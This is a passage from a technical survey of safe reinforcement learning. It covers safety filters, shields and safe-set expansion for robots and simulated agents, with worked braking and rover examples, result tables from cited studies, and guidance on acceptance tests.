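They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of an area occupied by a person. The robot walked near the area in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. Falling over counted as safe as long as the robot stayed out of the area. The barrier filter in the table corrected the walking commands of a policy that had trained without it. A higher setting made the filter more permissive.

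| Method | Walking, safe runs | Walking, return | Push, safe runs | Push, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

After a hard push, the FAITH robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person, which explains its low return. In walking, FAITH was slightly safer than the better barrier filter, with about 2 unsafe runs in 4,096 against 12. The comparison also changes two things at once, because FAITH uses a different filter and trains the policy with that filter in place.

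Training under FAITH is not safe, because the critic needs examples of unsafe states and the filter is unreliable until it has learned from them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem by Oh and colleagues doesn't cover the finished system for the same reason. They showed the system working on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but collected no statistics from that demonstration.

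### Robots that compete

An opponent makes the problem harder because it can look for weaknesses in the agent's caution. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster is at fault for a collision.

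A policy's exploitability is the gap between its worst-case result and the result that perfect play guarantees. In an even game, perfect play guarantees an average score of 0, so a policy whose worst-case average is −0.3 has an exploitability of 0.3. Two policies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem on filtered training to such games. Each player's perfect filter permits only actions that keep that player safe whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when players are restricted to safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, the filter would leave that policy unchanged, so the player would gain just as much in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium. The result doesn't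 cover an opponent that takes risks the filter would forbid.

Their method first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies through the filter, partly against earlier versions of themselves. In a simulated tournament where each pair of methods played 3,900 games, these policies had a higher win rate and lower measured exploitability than those from eight other safe-learning methods. The exploitability measure used only the strongest opponent in the tournament, so an opponent trained specifically to beat the policy might expose more weaknesses. The team also tested the robot against a human player, who used tactics the robot had not met in training.

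### Should an agent depend on its filter?

Depending on the filter has advantages. The agent can concentrate on its task, and designers can reuse one filter for many tasks as long as the environment and the failures to avoid stay the same. Safety rests on a component that they can examine separately. The equality between the best filtered policy and the best safe policy also assumes that the filter stays on, so by that standard an agent's reliance on it is not a flaw.

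An agent that depends on the filter may fail without it. With the filter removed, the drone with α = 1 earned 31 instead of 214, and the one with α = 0.1 earned 11, though both had looked excellent while the filter was running. Real filters sometimes stop working. UPSi, for example, lets the agent's actions through unchecked once it runs out of plans. An agent that has learned to rely on corrections could then be more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

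The drone with α = 10 suggests a compromise. It lost 3.4 points of return with the filter on, well within the variation between flights. Switching the filter off caused no further loss on average, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50 points, and the drone still broke its limits. Designers who keep the filter on can train with a penalty large enough to make the agent competent without it, and can measure the agent's dependence on the filter by switching it off in a simulator.

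## When the safe set leaves out safe states

An agent that trains under a filter can only find behaviour that the safe set allows. If the set leaves out safe states, the agent can stay just as safe, but it may be unable to find the policies that earn the most reward.

### What a smaller set costs

Suppose the designers of the car's filter don't trust the brakes and assume a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² instead of the true 5 m/s². The filter then requires v²/5 metres to the wall rather than v²/10. With 60 metres of clear road, it allows √(5 · 60) = 17.3 m/s, while the maximal safe set allows √(10 · 60) = 24.5 m/s. A car that follows the edge of the set from there takes 6.9 seconds to reach the wall instead of 4.9.

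Braking at 2.5 m/s² holds d − v²/5 constant, so this smaller set is still controlled-invariant. The theorem by Oh and colleagues therefore applies in its restricted form: the agent can converge to the best policy that stays inside the set. The cost of the omitted states, starting from state s, is

loss(s) = V_max(s) − V_small(s),

where V_max is the best return the agent can earn without leaving the maximal safe set, and V_small is the best it can earn without leaving the smaller one. The loss is never negative, since any way of staying in the smaller set is also a way of staying in the larger one. Its size depends on the task. A car that never needs to exceed 5 m/s loses only half a second each time it stops at the wall.

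Carelessly leaving out safe states can lead to crashes as well as reduce reward. Suppose a designer takes the maximal safe set and deletes every state between 10 and 20 metres from the wall. A car at 25 metres and 12 m/s is still in the set, but it needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it must stop in the deleted strip. The filter finds no permitted action, although the car is in no danger. If the filter then lets the agent's own actions through, the car may well hit the wall. Pruning repairs such a set by also deleting the states from which the agent can't avoid the strip.

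### When the goal is outside the set

A smaller set can also make the task impossible. Suppose the car earns 1 point for every second it stands within 10 metres of the wall, where there is a loading dock, and nothing elsewhere. If the safe set requires a gap of at least 20 metres, every permitted policy earns zero. More training doesn't help, because the filter always stops the car before it can reach the reward.

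The filter can still look excellent by the usual measure, because the agent never fails. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) therefore compare a safe agent with the best policy over all the states it could safely use, not just those in the set it was given. By that standard, an agent that can't enlarge its safe set may act suboptimally forever.

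### Signs in the training log

Designers rarely know the maximal safe set, so they have to infer from the agent's behaviour that theirs is too small. Three patterns in the log are worth looking for:

- The filter intervenes again and again at the same stretch of boundary.
- Returns rise quickly and then level off well below what the task seems to allow.
- The agent never visits some regions, and the edge of the visited area follows the formula for the safe set instead of any physical obstacle.

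Each pattern can also appear when the safe set leaves out no safe states. If the fastest route runs along the edge of the unsafe region, even a perfect filter will often intervene there. Returns also level off when a learning algorithm gets stuck, and an agent may ignore a region because it offers no reward.

The room left after an intervention is more informative. When the car reaches the edge of the smaller set at 60 metres and 17.3 m/s, full braking stops it 30 metres from the wall. At the edge of the maximal safe set, full braking would stop it exactly at the wall. If the fallback policy repeatedly leaves plenty of room at the same place, the set probably leaves out safe states there. Designers with a good simulator can check by loosening the set at that place and training again.

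### When to admit a new state

A filter can't simply let the agent try the omitted states, since some of them may have been left out for good reason. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, admit a state only if it passes three tests:

- The evidence shows that the state itself is not a failure.
- The agent can get back from it to the old safe set without leaving the states that passed the safety test.
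- The agent can get to it from the old set by moves whose every possible outcome is a state that is safe and has a way back.

This example shows what each test does in one round on a small map. A rover tips over on slopes steeper than 10 degrees. The map has two rows of four cells, with cells 1 to 4 on top and cells 5 to 8 directly below them. The safe set so far is cells 1 and 5, where the rover has measured a slope of 4 degrees. The designers know that the slope changes by at most 3 degrees from one cell to the next.

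They also know how the rover moves. It can drive to any cell that shares a side with its own, but it can't get out of the soft sand in cell 7, and when it drives from cell 2 to cell 3, it may slide into cell 7 instead.

| Cell | Steepest possible slope | Way back | Way there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7° | Drive left to cell 1 | From cell 1 | Admitted |
| 3 | 10° | Through cell 2 | From cell 2, but the rover may slide into cell 7 | Left out |
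| 4 | 13° | Not tested | Not tested | Left out |
| 6 | 7° | Drive left to cell 5 | From cell 5 | Admitted |
| 7 | 10° | None | Not tested | Left out |
| 8 | 13° | Not tested | Not tested | Left out |

The set grows from {1, 5} to {1, 2, 5, 6}. Removing cell 7 could have blocked another cell's path back to the old set, so the program repeats the return test until it removes no more cells. The larger set is controlled-invariant because the rover can always head back towards the old set without leaving the new one. UPSi uses the same principle when it adds states with a verified path into its old terminal set.

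The rover can now measure the slope in cells 2 and 6, which may show that more cells are within the limit. If cell 6 has a slope of 3 degrees, cell 8 can have a slope of at most 9 degrees and passes the safety test. But cell 8 stays out of the safe set because the only routes to it go through cells 4 and 7.

The rover could stand in the sand of cell 7 forever without tipping over, so the cell belongs to the maximal safe set. Roderick and colleagues call such regions "safe islands" and also exclude them, because an agent stuck on one can no longer do its task. Expansion under the return condition can therefore stop short of the maximal safe set even with perfect evidence, which is a real drawback when the agent's goal lies on such an island.

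### Exploring with known movements and unknown hazards

The rover example follows the grid version of Shinde and colleagues' method, in which the robot knows the probabilities of its own movements but has to discover the hazards by measuring. It admits a state x to the safety test's list if some known state z satisfies

u(z) + L · d(x, z) + ε ≤ q_T.

Here u(z) is a cautious upper estimate of the danger at z, L limits how fast the danger can change with distance d, ε allows for noise, and q_T is the highest acceptable value. Cell 3 passed because 4 + 3 · 2 = 10. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, which also gives a lower estimate for each state. A state may turn out to be safe if its upper estimate is too high but its lower one is acceptable. The program picks the most promising of these states on the way to the goal and sends the robot to measure at a known safe state nearby, so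 the robot measures where a larger safe set would help with the task.

In simulation, a ground robot moved among craters and other hazards on a fine grid. It moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The new method was compared with an earlier one that ignores such slips, adapted to check its intended next state. Over 80 runs, the new method reached the goal every time without breaking the safety limit. The earlier one reached it in 35% of runs and broke the limit in the other 65%.

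When positions are continuous, tracking the exact set is impractical, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return test. The robot should still be safe at each step, but it can get stuck. Their experiments covered 425 runs per method.

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| New method | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| New method, caution reduced when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

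In the last row, the program narrowed its safety estimates by 1% each time it found nowhere new to explore, down to a fixed minimum. This turned most of the stalled runs into successes but added about three violations per hundred runs. Designers face this trade-off when a safe set stops growing. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations and failed attempts to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

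In another test of the method, a simulated robot arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them by more than about 18 degrees. It succeeded in 82% of 55 runs and tipped a bottle too far in 4%. With slightly more randomness assumed in the arm's movements, it never tipped a bottle too far, but its success rate fell to 76%. A real arm also moved between Pringles cans filled with rocks and foam, but only in two demonstrations.

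### Learning about dangerous states from safe ones

Often the agent doesn't know what its actions will do either. Roderick and colleagues had already addressed this harder problem for finitely many states with the Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. If both ropes respond to each step in the same way, the walker can learn how the high rope responds by practising on the low one.

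The designers supply these analogies. For two state-action pairs, they specify which outcomes correspond and give an upper limit, Δ, on the total difference between the outcome probabilities. For identical ropes, Δ is 0. The agent can then use data from the practice rope as data about the real one, allowing for a difference of up to Δ.

The same idea could enlarge the car's set. With 60 metres of road and a speed of 15 m/s, the car is well inside the set written for braking at 2.5 m/s², so it can test its brakes without risk. If it never measures less than 4.8 m/s², the designers might write a new set for 4.5 m/s², which allows 23.2 m/s at 60 metres and recovers most of the lost speed. This works only if the brakes perform at 23 m/s much as they do at 15 m/s, and brakes that fade with heat would not.

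ASE picks the route to the goal that seems best if everything unknown turns out favourably. If ASE can prove that the route stays in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise the agent explores safe states that are analogous to the unproven states along the route or on the way back from it. ASE adds an action to the safe set only when the agent can return safely from every possible outcome of that action.

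That requires knowing all the outcomes, including rare ones. Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has at least a known probability τ. If τ is 0.1, the chance of a given possible outcome not occurring in 44 attempts is less than 1%, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097. Without such a limit, no number of attempts would rule out a rare disaster.

Their other assumptions are also strong:

- The agent starts with a safe set in which it can get from any state to any other.
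- It can also travel between any two states of the full returnable set, and never needs an extremely long time to do so.
- It knows in advance which actions are immediately dangerous.
- Every state and action on a way back to the current set has a close analogue inside that set.

The last of these is the most demanding. If one needed analogue is missing, the set may stop growing and the agent may never reach its goal. In return, ASE's theorem guarantees that, with a probability as high as the designers choose, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The theorem also gives a limit, polynomial in the size of the problem, on the number of steps where the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy in the returnable set.

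Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world of islands surrounded by danger and in a simple platform game, and ASE never entered an unsafe state in either. Three ordinary exploration methods, which also had the analogies, entered an average of between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world and between 83 and 768 in the game. ASE also took far fewer poor actions than the safe methods that enlarged their safe set in every direction. However, both worlds were small, and the team wrote the analogies to suit them.

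### Growing a set and then certifying it

Hashimoto and colleagues replace the analogies with a formula. In their linear decision processes, the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The weights are unknown, but the agent can learn them from data collected anywhere and apply them to states it has never visited.

The program starts with a small shield, which is a set of states and actions that keep it there with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. While it learns its task under this shield, it records what happens and searches the record for a larger set. It can't use that set straight away, because a search through many candidates favours those that look safe by luck. If 20 unsafe sets each have a 5% chance of passing a test on the same data, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

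Hashimoto and colleagues therefore split the work between two sets of data:

1. The program finds a candidate set in the data from training.
2. It collects fresh data from separate runs, under a policy fixed beforehand.
3. It tests the candidate once on the fresh data.
4. If every state in the candidate passes, the candidate replaces the old set.

The program won't accept a set that fails the N-step safety requirement described earlier, with a chosen level of confidence. Each new candidate set needs fresh data, and the risk of error adds up. If ten certificates each have 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

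The team tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They used two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 runs for each setting.

| Algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| DQN, shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
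| SARSA, shield | 30 | 20 |

With SARSA, the car reached the goal in three fewer runs out of 30 with the shield than without it. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the car needs to build up momentum near the edge of the safe set, where the shield restricts it most. The difference could easily be chance, though, and DQN reached the goal more often with the shield. They also tuned the confidence margin by hand, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these particular shields. The method works on a grid of states, which limits it to a few variables.

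### Dyna-SAuR: growing with a learned model

Neural networks can handle more variables, but without a formal guarantee. Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, needs no starting safe set. The designers supply only the failure set and recorded data. As in UPSi, an ensemble of networks predicts the effects of actions, and the algorithm treats these predictions as certain only where the networks agree.

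It then trains a filter entirely inside this model. The filter has to avoid failures and any state and action for which the model's predictions are uncertain. The task policy trains under the filter in the real environment and gathers new data. With more data, the networks' predictions agree for more states and actions, so the next filter can permit more of them. Eisele and colleagues repeat this cycle several times, training the filter and the policy from scratch each time.

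In a cart-pole task, the cart had to reach a goal at 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, without letting the pole tip too far. The initial data came from a controller that balanced the pole and stayed far from the goal. Returns rose gradually as the area of certainty spread towards the goal. No run had more than one failure. The established safe learning methods in the comparison had at least a hundred times as many failures and earned lower returns.

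In a check of five successive models, every prediction inside the certain area was accurate to within 0.01, but the region where predictions were that accurate was considerably larger. The team also tried to keep the filter from being needlessly strict. They penalised it for cutting off more actions than necessary and trained it more often on states from high-return runs, where excess caution would hurt most. When they removed the penalty on the cart-pole, the filter remained reliable but returns fell, which is fairly direct evidence that an overly strict filter lowers returns.

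On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR again had far fewer failures than the other methods and matched the best safe one, but its returns stagnated. Eisele and colleagues suspect that the certain area grew too slowly in so many dimensions. The algorithm does not deliberately collect data that would enlarge the area, and they suggest adding such exploration.

The failure counts also exclude the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. The cart-pole needed 30,000 steps of this data, and Walker needed 4,000,000, a hundred times as many as it took in each later cycle. For a real robot without suitable existing logs, most of the danger could come from collecting this initial data.

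### Learning the set and the task as one value

Instead of enlarging a set step by step, an agent can learn how far safety extends while it learns the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, do this with one joint value for each state and action. (A Bellman operator is the rule that updates a value from the values of the states that follow.) Leaving out a term that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1, the joint value is

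min{ task return still to come, K · smallest future safety margin under the current policy }.

If the current policy is heading for a failure, the margin is negative and so is the joint value, however high the reward. If the policy is safe and K is large enough, the task return is the smaller of the two, and the agent can simply maximise it. The safe set contains the states the current policy can keep safe, so it changes as the agent learns. Because the policy also pursues reward, the reward influences which safe states the set covers during learning.

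A low K has the same effect as a safe set that is too small. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory guarantees at least the return of the best policy that keeps a margin of 101/K. The margin is 1 unit when K = 101 and 0.1 when K = 1,010. If the best route runs along the edge, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough. Rao and colleagues also warn that a very high K can make learning numerically unstable.

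For finitely many states and a sufficiently large K, the agent's values provably converge to those of the best policy in the maximal safe set, even when an adversary disturbs its movements. The proof assumes that some margin remains under every safe policy of the relevant kind and that learning comes close to such policies. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent before learning gets that close, so early training belongs in a simulator.

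Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversary, with 1,500 test runs per task. Violations were close to zero on all of them. On ten of the tasks, the agent earned more reward than one with a conventional safety filter. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, it averaged 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the agent with the conventional filter. The conventional filters may have lowered reward by leaving out safe states, but they can also cause chattering, and the comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

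### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Needed at the start | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASE (Roderick and colleagues) | A safe set, analogies, known dangers, a lower limit on outcome probabilities | The whole of training, with high probability, and nearly the best return in the returnable set; finitely many states |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer (Shinde and colleagues) | A safe set, known movement probabilities, a limit on how fast danger changes | Safety and return on a grid, with high probability; no guarantee of return in continuous spaces |
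| Grow-then-certify (Hashimoto and colleagues) | A small shield, known features, fresh data for each new set | The ability to stay in a certified set for N steps, with chosen probability and confidence |
| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | The failure set and a large body of data | No formal guarantee; safety depends on the learned model |
| Unified Bellman operator (Rao and colleagues) | A safety margin function and a place to train where failures do no harm | The final policy: safety and the best return in the maximal safe set, for finitely many states |

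A small trusted set is the best starting point for an agent that has to learn on real hardware, because ASE, Safe Stochastic Explorer and grow-then-certify can all enlarge the set while the agent works. The choice among them depends on whether the designers know how the agent moves, which situations resemble each other, or which features determine the outcomes. Designers without a trusted set have to risk failure while collecting their first data or find a reliable simulator.

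## When the safe set admits dangerous states, and how tests show it

When a safe set admits doomed states, the filter approves the very actions that lead to a crash.

Suppose rain has cut the car's braking to 4 m/s², but the filter still uses 5 m/s². At 20 m/s the filter requires a gap of 40 metres, so a car 45 metres from the wall passes the check. The car needs v²/8, or 50 metres, to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 · 4 · 45) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s. If the agent holds its speed instead, the filter doesn't brake until the gap is 40 metres, and the impact speed rises to 8.9 m/s.

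### Four causes and their traces in the log

Designers can usually find the cause of such a crash if the log records, at every step, the state as the filter read it, the proposed and executed actions, the predicted next state and the margin.

| Cause | Example | Typical trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked hazard | A pit that nobody put on the list of failures | Failure without any prior intervention, although the predictions were accurate |
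| Wrong model of how actions work | Brakes weaker than assumed from the start | Failure while the fallback policy is in control, with prediction errors that all point the same way |
| Changed environment | Rain, or a new obstacle | Either of the patterns above, beginning at a particular time or place |
| Wrong reading of the state | A sensor that overstates the gap | Predictions and margins look correct up to the moment of failure |

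Full braking should hold the margin constant, but on the wet road the margin falls by 4 metres per second at first, which reveals the fault. One second after the filter starts braking at 40 metres, the car is 22 metres from the wall at 16 m/s, but the formula requires 25.6 metres at that speed. Any earlier hard braking on the wet road would have revealed the same error, even far from the wall.

A bad sensor is harder to spot. If it adds 5 metres to every reading, the filter starts braking when the real gap is 35 metres, and even a car with good brakes hits the wall at 7.1 m/s. The recorded margin stays at zero throughout, as it should, and the logged distance to the wall at impact is 5 metres. Designers need a second, independent measurement to catch this.

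If the agent fails and the filter did not intervene beforehand, the first cause to suspect is therefore an unmarked hazard. A large reading error can also cause such a failure, as can a filter that has stopped working, such as UPSi once it has run out of plans.

### Shrinking the set by a known error

If designers know that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s², they can compute the safe set with that figure. If the sensor can also overstate the gap by up to 2 metres, they add 2 metres to the required gap. Even on dry days, the required gap at 20 m/s then rises from 40 to 52 metres, and the highest permitted speed 60 metres from the wall falls from 24.5 to 21.5 m/s.

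Designers should put the braking error into the model and recompute the safe set, rather than add a fixed 10 metres to the old rule. The fixed margin looks simpler and gives the right gap for weak brakes at 20 m/s, but the shortfall is v²/8 − v²/10 = v²/40, which grows to 22.5 metres at 30 m/s. On a wet road, even full braking can't always keep a car inside the padded set. A car that is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully will be at 32 metres and 16 m/s a second later, where the padded rule requires 35.6 metres. The filter then finds no permitted action, although the car can still stop exactly at the wall.

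This remedy protects the car only up to the assumed bound. On ice that allows 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop. A larger margin around known hazards also doesn't protect against a hazard missing from the list.

### Shields for a range of probabilities

When outcomes are random, a model can have the right outcomes but the wrong probabilities. In the six-cell robot example, suppose designers watch 100 moves and see 10 gusts. Their best estimate of the probability of a gust is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. With 100 gusts in 1,000 moves, the interval narrows to between 8.2% and 12.0%.

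Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that holds for every probability in such intervals. They treat safety as a game in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities the data allow. The lowest failure probability that the agent can guarantee from state s then satisfies

β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′),

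with β = 1 in failure states.

The shield also keeps a budget, which is the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run. The shield allows an action if it can give every possible next state a budget of at least β(s′) without the worst-case average of these budgets exceeding the current budget.

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with a risk budget of 20%, and the probability of a gust is known to be 10%. If it stands still, a gust would push it onto the ice, where failure is certain, so that outcome needs a budget of 1. This leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.111 for the case without a gust. The robot can stand still once more, which leaves 0.012. That is too little to stand still again, so it has to step back. Its total risk is 19%. If the probability of a gust could be as high as 17.6%, the robot may stand still only once. The earlier shield, with a 10% threshold for each action, did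 not limit how many times the robot could stand still.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy this shield allows meets the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. Under some technical conditions, the shield also allows every policy that does. More data narrows the intervals and makes the shield less strict.

They tested it on six small tasks, including a game of Pacman on a 7-by-10 map. For each action in each state, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator, and they set the overall confidence to 95%. They compared their shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact.

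The point-estimate shield often earned high reward but frequently missed the required safety level with small and medium samples. The robust shield met the requirement wherever it could be built, but it earned less reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the robust shield's results approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities.

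The proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests. The tests used three random seeds and measured safety over 15 episodes, and four of the six tasks required only half of all runs to be safe. A shield that fails in one episode out of ten has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure.

The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so designers need a simulator or existing records. They must know which outcomes are possible or, as in ASE, assume a minimum probability for each.

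### Shields re-estimated during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of each action's outcomes while the agent learns its task. The designers supply the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its probability intervals and computes a new shield.

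The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action passes, the shield permits the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

Before the first update there are no data, so the shield judges every action unsafe and mostly uses this second rule. The 95% requirement therefore gives little protection in the first 1,000 episodes, when the agent has learned the least. The set of permitted actions changes abruptly at the first update, and the agent's reward temporarily dropped in three of the five test tasks. After one or two updates, most decisions passed the regular test in every task except one that involved another aircraft moving at random.

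The agent also ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks at random from all actions. Brorholt and colleagues included this because a cautious shield treats an action for which it has no data the same as one known to be dangerous. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two tasks. Because of these random steps, even a correct shield doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

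They trained 100 agents for each task and computed how often the final policies led to an unsafe episode.

| Task | Danger | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another aircraft that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Holes in the ground | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A more rewarding road with a risk of slipping | 5.12 | 0.0% |
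| Gravity | Being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield greatly reduced unsafe episodes in Gravity, where 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without it. But the 8.3% rate in Aircraft shows that the 95% requirement does not limit the risk over a whole episode. The shield's risk calculation starts from the present state and leaves out risks the agent has already taken, whereas the budget used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues includes them.

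Pessimism can make an adaptive shield more dangerous. In the Aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected enough data to narrow the uncertainty intervals there. Other routes looked worse because the agent had hardly tried them, so the shield kept the agent on the first route. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the share of unsafe episodes to 12.9%, while updating it every 2,000 lowered the share to 7.0%. No update frequency was best for all five tasks.

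Brorholt and colleagues put each new shield into use immediately. Hashimoto and colleagues are more careful and certify a new set on fresh data first. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) limits the risk in another way, by giving the agent a safety budget for inferences about unknown parameters. For example, if each estimate of the brakes has a 1% chance of being wrong, a budget of 5% allows five estimates.

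### When the agent may misread its state

All these shields look up the permitted actions for the current state, so they can approve a disastrous action if that state is misidentified. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a perception system that outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The case study is an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways using camera images.

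Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its camera puts the gap between 38 and 46 metres. No action is safe at 38 metres, so the filter rejects them all, even though the car would still have room to spare at 46 metres. Only better perception can make such rejections rarer without accepting more risk. Errors can also accumulate over many readings, as with the conformal threshold used by Mootz and colleagues. If each reading's set of possible states has a 99% chance of containing the true state and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 readings is 63%.

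*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) instead starts from the network's single best reading. It estimates how often each true state produces each reading, using intervals to account for limited data. It compares this kind of shield with the conformal one on the taxiing task, under uniform and adversarial perception errors. The adversarial test is useful because errors on a real taxiway may cluster where they are most dangerous.

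An agent can also narrow down its state by remembering what it has done and seen. The shield in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tracks every state the agent could be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the robot on six cells could be in cell 2 or cell 3, the shield blocks a step towards the cliff, because from cell 3 that step leads onto the ice.

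Shields are hard to compute because there are so many combinations of states. Ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each extra state roughly doubles that number. Carr and colleagues split the problem into smaller parts, compute a shield for each, and permit only actions that all the relevant shields allow. In a maze with traps, this cut the computing time on a 10-by-10 grid from 598 to 55 seconds. On a 20-by-20 grid, the undivided computation did not finish within the time limit, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds.

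These shields need the correct list of possible transitions, but not their exact probabilities. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may violate its safety rules if that list is wrong.

### Recoverability on unfamiliar maps

A filter can also compute the safe set from current sensor readings, so that it adapts when obstacles move. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot with a laser scanner. Ten times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot slowed to a stop. It checks the robot's clearance from 120 scanned points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, and checks that the robot ends in a state where it can remain safe.

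To avoid handling thousands of separate conditions, the filter combines the margins c₁, c₂, … into one number:

−(1/κ) · log(exp(−κc₁) + exp(−κc₂) + …).

The soft minimum −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κhᵢ) combines the safety margins hᵢ into one value. This value is never higher than the smallest margin, so if it is zero or more, all the margins are too. For margins of 1, 2 and 3 with κ = 2, it is 0.93. With only one value to constrain, the filter can calculate the smallest correction directly.

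Cinun and Hu trained the robot in simulation on five maps and tested it on three new ones, with 500 runs on each. The new maps were increasingly different from the training maps, with narrower passages and eventually obstacles of new shapes and sizes. A run failed if the robot hit something or fell over.

| Method | Failures, small change | Failures, medium change | Failures, large change |
|---|---|---|---|
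| No filter | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Barrier filter without a predicted stop | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
| SAFTER | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| SAFTER, no penalty for corrections | 0.2% | 1.8% | 20.6% |

Predicting a stop helps. On the training maps, SAFTER failed in 0.3% of runs, and in 4.9% when the filter was switched off after training. On a real robot, it completed 73.3% and 76.7% of runs on two layouts, with 30 runs on each, while the best other methods completed 63.3% and 16.7%.

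But a failure rate of 38.6% is far from a guarantee of safety. When Cinun and Hu ignored the filter's effect on the learning signal but left its corrections unchanged, the failure rate on the most changed map rose to 93.8%. If the filter alone had ensured safety, a worse policy could have made the robot slower or less successful, but it would not have caused so many failures.

This can happen because the theorem behind SAFTER assumes that corrections are continuous, that the robot's body follows commands on a flat plane, and that an acceptable correction exists. The real program acts only ten times a second and checks the stopping path only at selected moments. The filter also doesn't check balance, although falls count as failures. Designers should therefore test the filter and policy together, under conditions that differ from training by a known amount.

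### What an acceptance test should measure

Designers need several measures to decide whether a filter is good enough.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Violations during training | Count failed episodes, including those from collecting data and training the fallback policy |
| Violations after training | Freeze the policy and run new episodes under the expected conditions |
| Intervention rate | Divide the number of changed actions by the number of steps |
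| Unnecessary interventions | Replay each rejected action in a trusted simulator, followed by the best known fallback, and count those that stay safe |
| Steps with no permitted action | Count every step on which the filter had to relax its test or use an emergency rule |
| Loss of return | Subtract the agent's return from that of the best safe policy |

The intervention rate counts tiny and large changes alike, so designers should record the size of each correction too.

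A shield can intervene unnecessarily, blocking actions that would rarely cause an accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a game in which an agent had to evade a robot. The shield blocked actions that had a very low probability of causing a collision. Agents without the shield rarely came to harm, and it improved average reward only marginally. These interventions are necessary if even a rare collision is unacceptable, so designers need to set the acceptable risk before they count unnecessary interventions.

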